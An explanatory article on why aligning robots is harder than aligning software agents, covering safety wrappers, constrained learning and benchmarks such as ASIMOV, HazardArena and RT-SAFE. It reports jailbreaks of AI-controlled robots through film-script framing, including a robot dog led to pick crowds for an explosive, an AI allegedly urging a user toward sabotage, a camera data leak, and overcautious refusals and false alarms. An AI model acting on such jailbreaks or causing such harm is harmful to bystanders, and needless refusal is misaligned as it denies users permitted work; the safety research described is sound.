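# Why Alignment Is Harder for Robots than for Software Agents, and How Safety Wrappers Are Meant to Carry Over

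## What changes when an AI agent's output becomes motion

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses the physical world and acts on it through motors, in a continuous loop. Household robots, warehouse arms, drones and driverless cars can all be embodied agents. A software agent acts only on data, by running code, editing files or sending messages. Both raise the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend, within acceptable limits. The output to be aligned is text and commands for a software agent, but movement for an embodied agent, including where an arm goes, how hard a hand grips and when a wheel brakes.

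Robots and software agents increasingly use foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Robots long ran on separately engineered modules for perception, planning and control. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the nonprofit research group Physical AI Safety Institute, dates the shift to robot foundation models to late 2023. This shared technology has created interest in sharing safeguards too. Many of these are safety wrappers, separate layers that check, change or block an agent's choices before they take effect. Wrappers for software agents rely on how easily a computer can copy, pause and restore data, and physical motion is harder to copy, pause or reverse.

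### From an instruction to a motor command

Suppose someone tells a household robot to "clear the table". Cameras, joint sensors and sometimes touch sensors measure the room and the robot's body. The planner, a part of the software, turns the goal into a sequence of steps: pick up the nearest bowl, carry it to the counter, come back for the next. A fast, low-level controller carries out each step by sending commands to the motors many times a second. The motors move the arm, the sensors measure the result, and the loop repeats.

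Much of the information a robot works with is estimated. A camera image shows a bowl's shape but leaves its weight and slipperiness uncertain, and the arm may block the camera's view as it reaches. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in its place, but its gripper closes without securing the cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grip may not have suited that cup, or the motion may have come too late, and the missed grasp alone is not enough to tell which. Even if the robot makes every motion correctly, a separate check is needed to establish that the cup is clean.

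The parts of the chain run at very different speeds. Figure's *Helix*, which announced a system for humanoid robots, explains that models that understand images and language are general but slow, while networks trained for movement are fast but narrow. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later system with three layers. The slowest interprets the scene and issues goals such as carrying the bowls to the counter. A faster network turns camera, touch and joint readings into target positions for every joint 200 times a second. A third, small network handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second, a job that previously took 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A humanoid using this system unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher across a full-sized kitchen in four minutes, taking 61 actions without human help. Among other designs, *NebulaVLA* (2026) pairs a planner that runs about 10 times a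 second with a controller that runs about 20 times a second, and the humanoid system *LeVERB* (2025) runs its two levels at 10 and 50 times a second.

A foundation model in this chain may only identify objects, or it may serve as the planner. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, so one network does work that used to require separate perception, planning and control modules.

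*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. About four billion of them process images and language, and a separate "action expert" of 860 million generates the movements. The model receives camera images, the robot's joint positions, an overall task such as "clean the kitchen" and a current subtask such as "open the fridge door". A person or a second network of the same design can supply the subtask. The subtask doesn't specify how the hand should grip the handle, so an image generator also draws what the cameras should show a moment later. Ai and colleagues call this generator a world model. More broadly, the term means the description of the surroundings, and of how they change, that an agent or a wrapper relies on.

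Google DeepMind keeps the planner and the VLA separate. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented a system in which a reasoning model monitors the room, plans the steps and directs a VLA that moves the body. In November, the company released a newer VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced as the company's most capable.

The form of a VLA's output affects how a safety wrapper can check it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the documentation for a VLA that runs on the robot itself, lists text, images and joint readings as inputs and "robot actions as numerical values" as the output. A filter that looks for harmful language can't check those numbers. A wrapper at that point has to work out from them where the arm will go and what is in its path.

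Latency, the time between an observation and the action based on it, is a further constraint. According to *Kairos* (2026), a paper on running such models efficiently, robots need a new action about every 33 milliseconds, while a large model takes hundreds of milliseconds to compute one. Developers therefore let the model produce a "chunk" of several future actions at once and compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a robustness test for VLAs, reports that an arm controlled by one model, OpenVLA-OFT, performs an action every 50 milliseconds, but the network runs only once every eight actions, or every 400 milliseconds. Between runs, the arm still corrects for its own measured position, but the network receives no new image of the room, so a person who steps up to the table does not affect the motion until the next chunk.

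### Specifications, guarantees and their assumptions

A wrapper can sit between the user and the planner, between the planner and the VLA, or just in front of the motors. It always needs a safety specification, a precise statement of which states or sequences of actions are acceptable. "The arm never touches a person while it is moving" can serve as one, but for "Be careful around children", someone must first define "careful" in terms a machine can check. A wrapper also needs a fallback, the behaviour it switches to when it rejects the agent's choice. For a robot arm this is often a controlled stop, but stopping can itself be harmful for some machines, such as a drone in flight. Engineers call a wrapper a shield when they compute its permitted actions from a formal model of the world.

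Some wrappers come with a proof that the specification will hold if stated assumptions about the world are true, but the proof does not establish that those assumptions are true.

The distance at which a safety wrapper must trigger a stop depends on how quickly it reacts, how quickly the robot brakes and how fast the person moves. In an invented example, an arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second. The wrapper takes 0.25 seconds to notice the person and react, and the brakes then slow the arm by 2 metres per second every second. The arm travels 0.25 metres before braking starts and another 0.25 metres while it brakes, and stops after 0.75 seconds. A person walking towards it at no more than 1.5 metres per second covers at most 1.125 metres in that time, so the gap shrinks by at most 1.625 metres. If these figures hold, a wrapper that triggers the stop whenever the gap falls to 1.7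 metres guarantees that the moving arm will not touch the person.

Suppose a child runs towards the arm at 3 metres per second. The child covers 2.25 metres before the arm stops, so the necessary gap grows to 2.75 metres, and the arm can hit the child while it is still moving. The proof is valid, but one of its assumptions was false. The guarantee would also fail if the floor were wet, the brakes were worn or the child were hidden behind a chair.

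The trigger distance also illustrates a viable state, meaning one from which at least one course of action stays safe from then on. At 1.7 metres the arm can still stop in time if the person keeps to walking pace, but at 1 metre, with both still moving at full speed, it can't. A wrapper must therefore intervene while the state is still viable rather than wait for a violation.

The assumptions about perception are the hardest to verify. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded a research lab for physical AI safety, point out that checking any property of the physical world first requires turning the world into a machine-readable description, and that this step relies on unproven AI systems. The "1.7 metres" in the calculation, for example, is a camera system's estimate. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that stop the robot when they detect a person entering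 its working area, but acknowledges that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Three kinds of safety

The arm in the calculation can satisfy its specification and still cause serious harm. Action safety means keeping motion within physical limits such as distance, speed and force. Decision safety means choosing an action that is appropriate in its context. A robot that slowly and gently hands a knife to a toddler stays within its speed and force limits but makes an unsafe decision. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test whether foundation models understand common-sense facts such as that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should give a child a hot cup of coffee.

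Developers of language models have put much work into preventing harmful text, and a robot can inherit some of that training. But in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that an instruction without a single harmful word can lead to a hazardous motion, and that text filters do not check whether an action respects the limits of the body, the room or the hardware. For example, "Put the pan on the table" contains no harmful words, but a robot that follows it could burn someone if the pan is hot and the person's hand is resting on the table.

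Human-centred safety concerns how people experience a robot over time. The robot should stay predictable and trustworthy to those around it, which includes moving in ways they can anticipate and keeping the distance they expect. A robot that swings its arm close to someone's face fails this test, even if it leaves a safe margin every time. Trusting a robot too much is also a danger. The Physical AI Safety Institute warns that people may trust a machine with a body more readily than one without, especially if its makers designed it to be expressive.

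Action safety is by far the easiest of the three to specify, because distances and forces are numbers. Decision safety requires defining which changes of state are safe. Alt and colleagues consider this an open problem for a robot in a kitchen with a child in it, because there are too many possible scenarios to list and nobody can say in advance which ones a list has missed.

### Software safeguards and their physical counterparts

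Operators of software agents have a familiar set of tools for catching mistakes that training did not prevent. Each has a counterpart in robotics.

| Safeguard | For a software agent | For an embodied agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox: a closed environment in which the agent can act | A copy of the files and programs, cut off from the originals | A simulator or a fenced-off test area, where friction, lighting and people differ from those in a real home |
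| Trial run: testing one proposed action before it counts | The same command, run on the copy, with a result that anyone can inspect | A prediction from a world model, which may be wrong about weight, grip or bystanders |
| Human approval | The program waits, and its data can stay unchanged in the meantime | The room keeps changing while the reviewer decides |
| Log | A record of the commands and the data they changed | Sensor readings and the robot's own estimates, which can miss what really happened |
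| Rollback | Restoring a saved state | Moving the arm back, which does not mend a broken glass |

Some researchers conclude from this comparison that tools that provide guarantees in software provide only estimates in the physical world. A software agent's environment consists of data inside systems that people built, so an operator can copy it exactly, halt it between two steps and restore it to an earlier state. None of this is possible with a kitchen. A simulator only approximates the kitchen, a log records only what the robot's sensors registered, and a safety filter checks the planned motion against estimated positions of people and objects, which may be wrong. A falling pan also can't be paused while someone approves the robot's response. The researchers therefore argue that the software toolkit does not carry over intact, and that safeguards for robots must be in place beforehand and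 act on their own in the time available.

A software agent's actions can also be hard to reverse or to test in advance. Restoring a database does not recover a payment the agent sent to a fraudster. If the agent publishes a customer's medical file, the operator can delete the page but not the copies that strangers have made. A sandbox can reproduce the operator's own programs exactly, but not the other companies' servers and the people that a deployed agent deals with. Backups and sandboxes therefore provide guarantees only for effects that stay inside systems the operator controls, and many useful actions reach outside those systems.

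Some cases are partly physical and partly digital. The Physical AI Safety Institute recounts an experiment in which the language model Claude, while steering a robot, caused an ordinary data leak by photographing confidential material with the robot's camera and giving the picture to the user.

Software agents and robots differ most clearly in how their actions can be held for approval. A payment becomes final at an identifiable command, and a safety wrapper can hold that command for an hour while the money stays in the account. A robot carrying a full pan across a kitchen issues thousands of small commands, none of which is obviously the one that leads to a spill, and it keeps moving while someone decides whether to approve them.

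Irreversible actions are also more common in the physical world. A designer can list the few commands a software agent uses to move money, delete backups or contact outsiders, and require approval only for those. Feng and colleagues treat irreversible actions as the typical case for embodied agents, so they count the ability to recover after a failure as a separate safety requirement. Mistakes also often create new problems. Gao and colleagues note that a failure can leave the robot in a state from which the original plan cannot continue. For example, the robot may have broken the bowl it needed and left pieces on the floor where it has to walk.

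Withdrawing a faulty model is also harder for robots. If a software agent runs on central servers, its provider can replace it there. Alt and colleagues point out that to shut down or reconfigure a fleet of robots, technicians may have to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection to every robot would reduce that work but weaken security and privacy. The split between guarantees and estimates overstates the difference between robots and software agents, which is real but one of degree, and comes close to a difference in kind only where waiting is concerned.

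### The case that a body makes safety easier

*Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes as a thought experiment that a body is a built-in safety feature. A body confines an agent to one place and a narrow stream of experience. Nerve signals, muscles and the inertia of matter come between the wish to move a cup and the cup's movement. An intelligence spread across a network would lack these buffers, so its actions could take effect very fast and over a very wide area. The essay offers no evidence about actual systems, and its larger claims about consciousness are speculation.

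A robot arm bolted to a workbench can hurt only the people within its reach, and a single failure usually harms one person or a few. A software agent can send the same damaging message to a million people within minutes. Robots are also still clumsy. The Physical AI Safety Institute, which argues for taking the risks seriously, says researchers usually report success rates of around 80 to 90 per cent for robot foundation models in controlled tests. It expects that customers will not accept machines that fail so often in their homes, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent ordinary accidents. It also accepts that an AI system seeking a physical effect today could more easily persuade a person to act than control a robot.

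Robotics also has decades of safety engineering behind it, in which Feng and colleagues trace three stages. Functional safety developed around industrial robots and deals with component failures and software faults. Engineers analyse the hazards and set a required level of reliability for each protective function. Physical safety came with robots that work beside people, and its standards include tables of how much force and pressure different parts of the human body can tolerate. Behavioural safety is the most recent stage and has the fewest settled rules. It concerns harm caused by the agent's own decisions while every component works as intended. Alt and colleagues consider driverless cars, which already operate widely, to have the best-established safety practice of any branch of physical AI.

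It is less certain how much of this carries over to general-purpose robots. The older methods deal mostly with machines that perform one narrow task, for which engineers can clearly define safety. A factory robot, for instance, must not strike anyone who enters its workspace. Safety for cars centres on avoiding collisions, but a robot that clears a table could not do its job under a rule against contact, because it has to touch almost everything on the table.

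The claim that bodies keep harm local is weaker when many robots run the same model. A rare arrangement of objects that misleads one household robot will mislead every robot with the same software that encounters it. Inertia keeps a robot from speeding up quickly, but it also keeps it from stopping quickly, which is why the arm in the earlier calculation needed a quarter of a metre to brake.

Giving an AI system a body also removes a check on it, because a system without one must usually find a person willing to act for it. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites a lawsuit over Google's Gemini, which allegedly told a user to stage a "catastrophic accident" to destroy a truck at a storage site by Miami's airport. The man waited, no truck came, and he went home. A capable robot with the same instructions would not have needed his cooperation.

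Feng and colleagues call the three stages cumulative, meaning that a robot running on a foundation model needs mechanical interlocks and limits on contact force as much as its predecessors did, along with protection against its own bad decisions. Google DeepMind similarly advises users of its on-device VLA to add a reasoning model to judge whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers to prevent collisions and limit force, and safety mechanisms built for the particular hardware.

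## Household robots: the same instruction can be safe or harmful

A household robot pouring boiling water can tilt the kettle and move its arm in exactly the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, uses this example to explain why training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests doesn't settle how a robot should act. A chatbot should withhold a bomb recipe no matter who asks, so developers can train it to always refuse such requests. But "Pour the water" is usually harmless and becomes dangerous only when a hand is under the spout.

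Chatbots also need context to judge whether a request is harmful. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may come from a nurse or from someone who means to poison a relative. But a chatbot's evidence is mostly in the conversation, while a robot has to find much of its evidence in the room, which can change after the robot has accepted the instruction. Some developers already measure content safety and physical safety separately. For example, the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model that plans a robot's steps, reports one result for compliance with Google DeepMind's rules on harmful content and another for performance on physical safety benchmarks (Google DeepMind, 2026).

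*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Robotics*, argues that robots need layered safeguards that take account of context, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. Barez, a co-author, describes tests in which AI-controlled robots rejected commands such as "hit that person" but complied when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, the researchers got a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

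Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists the three defences that the researchers recommend. Developers would write clearer rules, sometimes called a constitution, into the AI's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any request. They would add safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole machine. They would also train models on data that includes safety information, to help the models recognise when an action is safe.

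The film script gets a malicious request past a model's refusals, whereas the kettle can hurt someone even though the user means well. Written rules such as a constitution help mainly with the well-meaning user, since someone who can persuade a model to ignore its training may also persuade it to ignore those rules. Barez therefore wants some safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. These zones would prevent many blows, but a robot has to reach inside them to help someone out of bed.

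### Why written rules fall short

Most norms of physical safety in a home are unwritten. Barez points out that traffic laws and signals let engineers anticipate what a driverless car must do, and that a kitchen has no equivalent. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what a robot would need to know: a soft toy must not go on a hot stove, a wine glass must stay upright while being carried, and a person with a nut allergy must not get peanuts. The right behaviour can also vary within one place. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot may need to move through a hallway differently when it is crowded, when it is empty and during an emergency.

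A well-written rule protects people only if the robot perceives that it applies. A robot with the rule "never pour hot water on a person" can still break it if a tea towel hides the person's hand or if the robot mistakes the hot water for cold. Sermanet and colleagues describe a more extreme case where someone tells a robot to deliver the cake it is carrying on its back, but the package is really a bomb. They conclude that no constitution can help if the robot has no trustworthy information about the package.

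Other harms depend on intent or consent, which no sensor measures. A rescuer giving chest compressions may crack a person's ribs, and so may an attacker kneeling on someone's chest. A force sensor could record similar pressures in both cases. To tell them apart, a robot has to infer from the circumstances what the person pressing is trying to do and what the person underneath would want, or ask.

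Rules against harm have the same problem. Sermanet and colleagues observe that a robot strictly following the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids injuring a human being, might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. Changing the rule to "minimise harm" would allow the surgery even if the patient had refused it. One of the constitutions they generated does tell the robot to obtain consent "before performing any actions", but taken literally, this would require the robot to ask before picking up each bowl.

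### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmarks

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to produce the missing rules automatically. They started with photographs from homes and offices. A model that understands images and text proposed a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The first model then invented several contexts for the new picture, with desirable and undesirable instructions for each, and wrote rules to prevent the undesirable ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Context mattered here too, since cutting off a table leg with the chainsaw might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the table.

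The researchers combined the rules into constitutions. In some cases, they added a rule only if it covered something new and didn't conflict with the others. They also had a language model amend rules repeatedly, each time generating a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result and rewriting the rule to cover it.

The researchers also drew dangerous situations from hospital records. They used 338,265 injury cases from 2023, which about 100 American hospitals had reported to a national surveillance system. A language model turned the cases into short scenarios, such as a man slicing carrots on a mandoline who is told to forget the guard. The researchers tested the constitutions on these scenarios, although the rules in the generated constitutions came only from the edited images. The rules still carried over somewhat. On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements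 89.7 per cent of the time without a constitution and 94.7 per cent with the best generated one.

The full set of tests, called the ASIMOV benchmark, measures judgement rather than movement. A model receives a situation and an instruction and answers whether the instruction violates its constitution. If it has no constitution, it answers whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the percentage of answers that match those of human raters. The researchers also ran an adversarial version, in which they prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey any constitution.

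| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal prompt | Adversarial prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines based on what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues highlight the 84.3 per cent, but most of that improvement occurs under the adversarial prompt. Under the normal prompt, the long constitution scores about four percentage points higher than no rules, and two lines about a good person score slightly higher still. Detailed rules are most useful when the model's judgement is compromised, because following a rule like "do not leave the fenced area" requires no view about what is good. They are also slow to process, which is a problem for a robot that has to act quickly. The constitution with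 the best average score is almost 300,000 characters long.

In live demonstrations, the system correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, which it classified as fragile, and an egg, which it classified as a living thing. The researchers count the banana as a failure of common sense but regard the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, tests how well models recognise danger in text, pictures and video. Jindal and colleagues used it to test the leading models of September 2025. Given a written scenario, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury from four choices with an average accuracy of 92.3 per cent. Top models scored only 74 per cent when judging how a proposed action would affect the risk. Some models were also less accurate on video than on text, with gaps of 27 per cent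 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5.

Models did worst on tests of the robot's own physical limits. For example, a model might be told that its robot can't lift anything over 20 kilograms, then asked to point to the objects in a picture that it can safely lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6 and 75 per cent of responses included a forbidden object. Extra reasoning time generally helped, but no major model got below 30 per cent. When Jindal and colleagues trained a Google robotics model on just 200 such examples, it made fewer violations than any other model. The training examples came from the same automated process as the test, so the result may overstate how well the training would carry over to real kitchens.

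Newer models do better on some of these tasks. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the July 2026 model outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models at following physical safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and resumed work once the area cleared. However, the model was still off by 0.96 seconds on average in a test of finding the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. At an assumed flow of 50 millilitres per second, stopping that late would spill about 48 millilitres.

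Google DeepMind introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, alongside the same model. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. A robot can establish consent most directly by asking, but it must first recognise that consent is in doubt.

### HazardArena: safe and unsafe twins

A model that answers questions about danger correctly may still control a robot dangerously. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in VLAs. Clumsiness can confound such tests, because a robot that drops a knife on the way to a baby can look as safe as one that refuses to hand it over.

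The benchmark pairs safe and unsafe scenarios that require nearly the same movement. For example, a robot might put a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stovetop in the unsafe one. If it can do the first but doesn't do the second, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason. The benchmark contains 51 risk scenarios covering food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity.

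It also records how far the robot gets. An "attempt" means the robot's hand comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, and a "commit" means the robot reaches a position from which the harm is imminent and nearly irreversible. "Success" in an unsafe scenario means the harm occurs. A robot that carries a power bank to the stovetop but fumbles it at the last moment counts as a commit, even though nothing burned.

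For the main experiment, the researchers trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, with no unsafe instructions. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed the matching unsafe tasks more often. After training, π0, an earlier relative of the π0.7 system, completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks and 33 per cent of the unsafe ones. It reached the commit stage in 61 per cent of the unsafe runs, so many of its apparently harmless failures were near misses.

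The pattern also appeared on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby and an operator ready to press an emergency stop. Over 100 trials per instruction, π0 completed an average of 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the unsafe ones. In the handover task involving the mannequin, the figures were 89 and 82 per cent.

These results are less surprising given that nothing in the training rewarded the models for refusing. A deployed robot might also have a separate planner that rejects such instructions before they reach the VLA. In one respect, the test is easier than a real home, because the paired instructions differ in wording and a model could detect the danger from the word "stovetop". In a home, the instruction "pour the water" is the same whether or not someone's hand is under the spout.

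Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a safety wrapper, in which a second model checked the scene and the instruction and could replace the VLA's action with a command to hold still. On average it caught 77 per cent of the hazards. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every hazard to property, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. It also raised false alarms in a third of the safe fire scenarios.

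The other remedy changed the VLA itself. The researchers added automatically generated demonstrations in which the robot approaches the work area and returns to a safe position without completing the unsafe task. In simulation, this cut π0's unsafe completions from 33 to 4 per cent without reducing its success on safe tasks. On the real arm, it cut unsafe completions from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent. The remaining failures in simulation clustered in tasks where the safe and unsafe versions look and sound alike, such as handing something to a baby. Chen and colleagues suspect the model learned to recognise surface features of dangerous instructions. The added demonstrations came from the same family of scenarios as the test, so the low rates are weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar hazards.

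Refusing is also the wrong response to many household risks. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) highlights tasks where the instruction is neutral but a danger arises as the robot carries it out. For example, a robot frying an egg should turn off the burner afterwards. A wrapper that halts the robot as soon as it detects a fire risk could leave the burner on.

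### Training safety into the policy

Refusal demonstrations show a robot particular actions to avoid. Constrained learning instead lets it learn by trial and error, with separate scores for doing the task and for causing harm. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this method to a VLA's policy, the learned mapping from the robot's observations to its actions. They define the safety requirements, deliberately provoke a wide range of unsafe behaviour, train the policy to reduce it and then test the result.

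Each run of a task earns a total reward R for progress and incurs a total cost C for safety violations. The training objective is:

maximise E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ b

E is the expected value, or the average over many runs, and b is the highest average cost that the designers will accept. A common way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty. The training algorithm maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − b), where λ can't fall below zero. While the average cost is above b, the algorithm raises λ, which penalises violations more heavily and makes the policy more cautious. When the average cost is below b, the algorithm lowers λ, and the policy can shift back towards higher reward.

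SafeVLA reduced the cumulative cost of safety violations by 83.58 per cent compared with the previous best method. The improvement is large, but it is measured across all runs and doesn't establish that any particular run is safe.

In an invented example, breaking a plate has a cost of 1, scalding a person has a cost of 100, and the limit b on average cost is 0.1. A robot that breaks a plate in one run out of ten has an average cost of 0.1. So does a robot that never breaks a plate but scalds someone in one run out of 1,000. Both satisfy the constraint, so the algorithm ranks the first robot higher only if it earns more reward.

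Because costs are never negative, the share of runs with a cost of at least k can't exceed b/k, so a policy that truly meets the limit can scald someone in at most one run out of 1,000. But if 10,000 robots each pour ten hot drinks a day, that still allows 100 scaldings a day. Setting b to zero would rule them out in theory, because any scalding would raise the average above zero. In practice, the designers can only estimate the average from a limited number of trials, and a policy that scalds someone once in 1,000 runs has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through 500 trials without scalding anyone. The average also covers only the kinds of rooms and people that appear in the trials.

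A robot can cause harm while learning by trial and error. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that feedback from physical trials is expensive to collect and that unsafe exploration has very different consequences from a chatbot's bad sentence. Developers can let a chatbot write thousands of harmful answers and penalize them, but they can't let a robot scald people so that it learns not to. *SafeDojo* (2026) has the robot practice in a video world model, which predicts what the camera would show after each action and estimates the risk of a collision. The robot can make its mistakes in simulation, but it learns only about dangers that the world model predicts correctly.

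Nothing in this method enforces the limit after training, so *VLSA* (2025) criticises it for treating safety as a soft objective. *ShieldVLA* (2026) objects that penalties on average cost often leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious. It instead trains a second network to estimate from camera images which states are still safe. The policy learns to maximise reward in those states and to recover near unsafe ones, so a high reward can't compensate for a dangerous position. Across five benchmarks, this reduced cumulative safety cost by 57 per cent on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA. ShieldVLA isn't a shield in the strict sense, because its safe region is only a learned estimate.

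Every version of constrained learning also needs someone or something to decide what counts as a cost. A collision is fairly easy to detect, but Chen and colleagues point out that this kind of training mostly addresses how a robot carries out an action and doesn't directly test whether it should refuse a feasible one. ShieldVLA gets its safety scores from a model that rates images against a written rubric, so people don't have to label costs by hand. If that model missed the same kinds of harm as the judge in HazardArena, it would assign no cost to throwing away a wedding ring, and training would not teach the policy to avoid it.

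## A simulated street: the world moves while the model thinks

A robot can learn which actions are dangerous and still cause harm by choosing the right action too late. Many tests of robot judgement can't detect this because the simulator pauses during inference, while the model computes its answer. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks both with the world paused during inference and with it still moving.

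### A delivery robot with 16 possible actions

The benchmark puts a delivery robot on 36 routes across five simulated city maps, with pedestrians, vehicles, traffic lights and hazards such as oil on the ground. The robot is controlled by a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. At each step, the model receives the robot's camera view and the direction of the next point on the route, then picks one of 16 actions: six turns, three waits of one to three seconds, and seven moves of one, two or four metres. The robot moves at 2 metres per second and stands still while the model decides.

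Xu and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. In the hard setting, which has the most pedestrians and vehicles, each model attempted every route in both modes, making 288 runs per mode in total. They then repeated the real-time runs with higher reasoning effort. A run counts as safe only if the robot arrives without a collision, hazard contact or traffic violation.

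| Hard setting, eight models | World paused | Real time | Real time, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Reached it safely | 19.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 | 62.0 |
| Collisions while the model was deciding | 0 | 34.31 | 56.1 |
| Collisions while the robot was acting | 3.31 | 6.38 | 5.9 |
| Runs ended by a vehicle collision | 25 | 17 | 14 |

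The robot reached its destination about as often in real time as when the world paused while the model was thinking, but it had 12 times as many collisions, about 84 per cent of them while the model was still deciding. Only two of the 288 real-time runs were safe, compared with 57 when the world paused. The completion rate doesn't reflect this because collisions with pedestrians don't end a run. At the default reasoning effort, every failed run in either mode ended in a collision with a vehicle.

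The paused test also poorly predicted which model would do best in real time. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions when the world was paused, at 1.22 per run, but it had 36.64 in real time. Fable had the fewest in real time, at 18.94. Grok went from 2.69 when paused to 78.36 in real time, the most of any model.

Fable took an average of 5.8 seconds per decision at its default effort. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 8 metres in that time. At its highest effort, Fable took 51.9 seconds, long enough for the pedestrian to walk about 73 metres. By then, the people in the camera image may have left the street, and others who weren't in the image may be in front of the robot.

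In one recorded decision, a model was shown a pedestrian directly ahead and chose to wait one second to let them pass. The choice was reasonable for the image the model had received, but making it took 5.83 seconds, enough time for the pedestrian to walk eight metres before the wait began.

The effect also appears in another benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 dynamic tasks with the world paused and 17 in real time, according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026). Software agents can face the same problem if their data changes quickly. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tested language-model agents in environments that keep changing as they reason. Agents that ran quick reactions and slower planning in parallel did best, and their advantage grew as time limits tightened.

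### When more reasoning makes things worse

More reasoning improved some of Fable's decisions. Between its default and highest effort, its progress along the route rose from 1.69 to 1.88 metres per decision, and its collisions while acting fell from 5.4 to 4.2 per run. But each decision took about nine times as long, and collisions while deciding rose from 13.6 to 60.7.

The total time a robot spends waiting for decisions predicts collisions better than the time per decision does. Average response time explained 78.4 per cent of the variation in collisions, while response time multiplied by the number of decisions explained 93.4 per cent. These are correlations across only eight models, but individual results fit the pattern. At its lowest effort, Fable answered in 2.8 seconds but needed about twice as many decisions to cover a route, so its total deciding time barely changed, and its collisions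 rose from 18.9 to 25.3. GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer collisions at its highest effort than at its default, because it needed so many fewer decisions that its total deciding time fell slightly.

Some researchers therefore let the amount of reasoning vary. *DIRECT* (2026) found that reasoning at length improved a robot planner's results on multi-step tasks but was unnecessary in many scenes. *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026) trains a policy that sets the computing budget from moment to moment, weighing a better plan against a faster reaction. Varying the reasoning avoids unnecessary delay, but it can't help much when a situation is both hard to understand and changing quickly.

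### How dangerous were the collisions?

A robot standing still on a pavement can't drive into anyone, so most of the real-time collisions were probably pedestrians or moving objects bumping into it. Real pedestrians would usually walk around a stationary robot, but Xu and colleagues describe their simulated pedestrians as "scripted" and don't say that they yield.

The simulator's documentation suggests that pedestrians often don't step aside for a stopped robot, since neither of the two papers on it describes them doing so. *SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the simulator underneath the benchmark, lists keeping personal space among its social behaviours. But the walking routine it sets out responds only to vehicles and traffic signals, and it mentions local avoidance only at intersections. *SimWorld-Robotics* (Zhuang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a related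 version in which pedestrians follow preassigned paths and wait at red lights.

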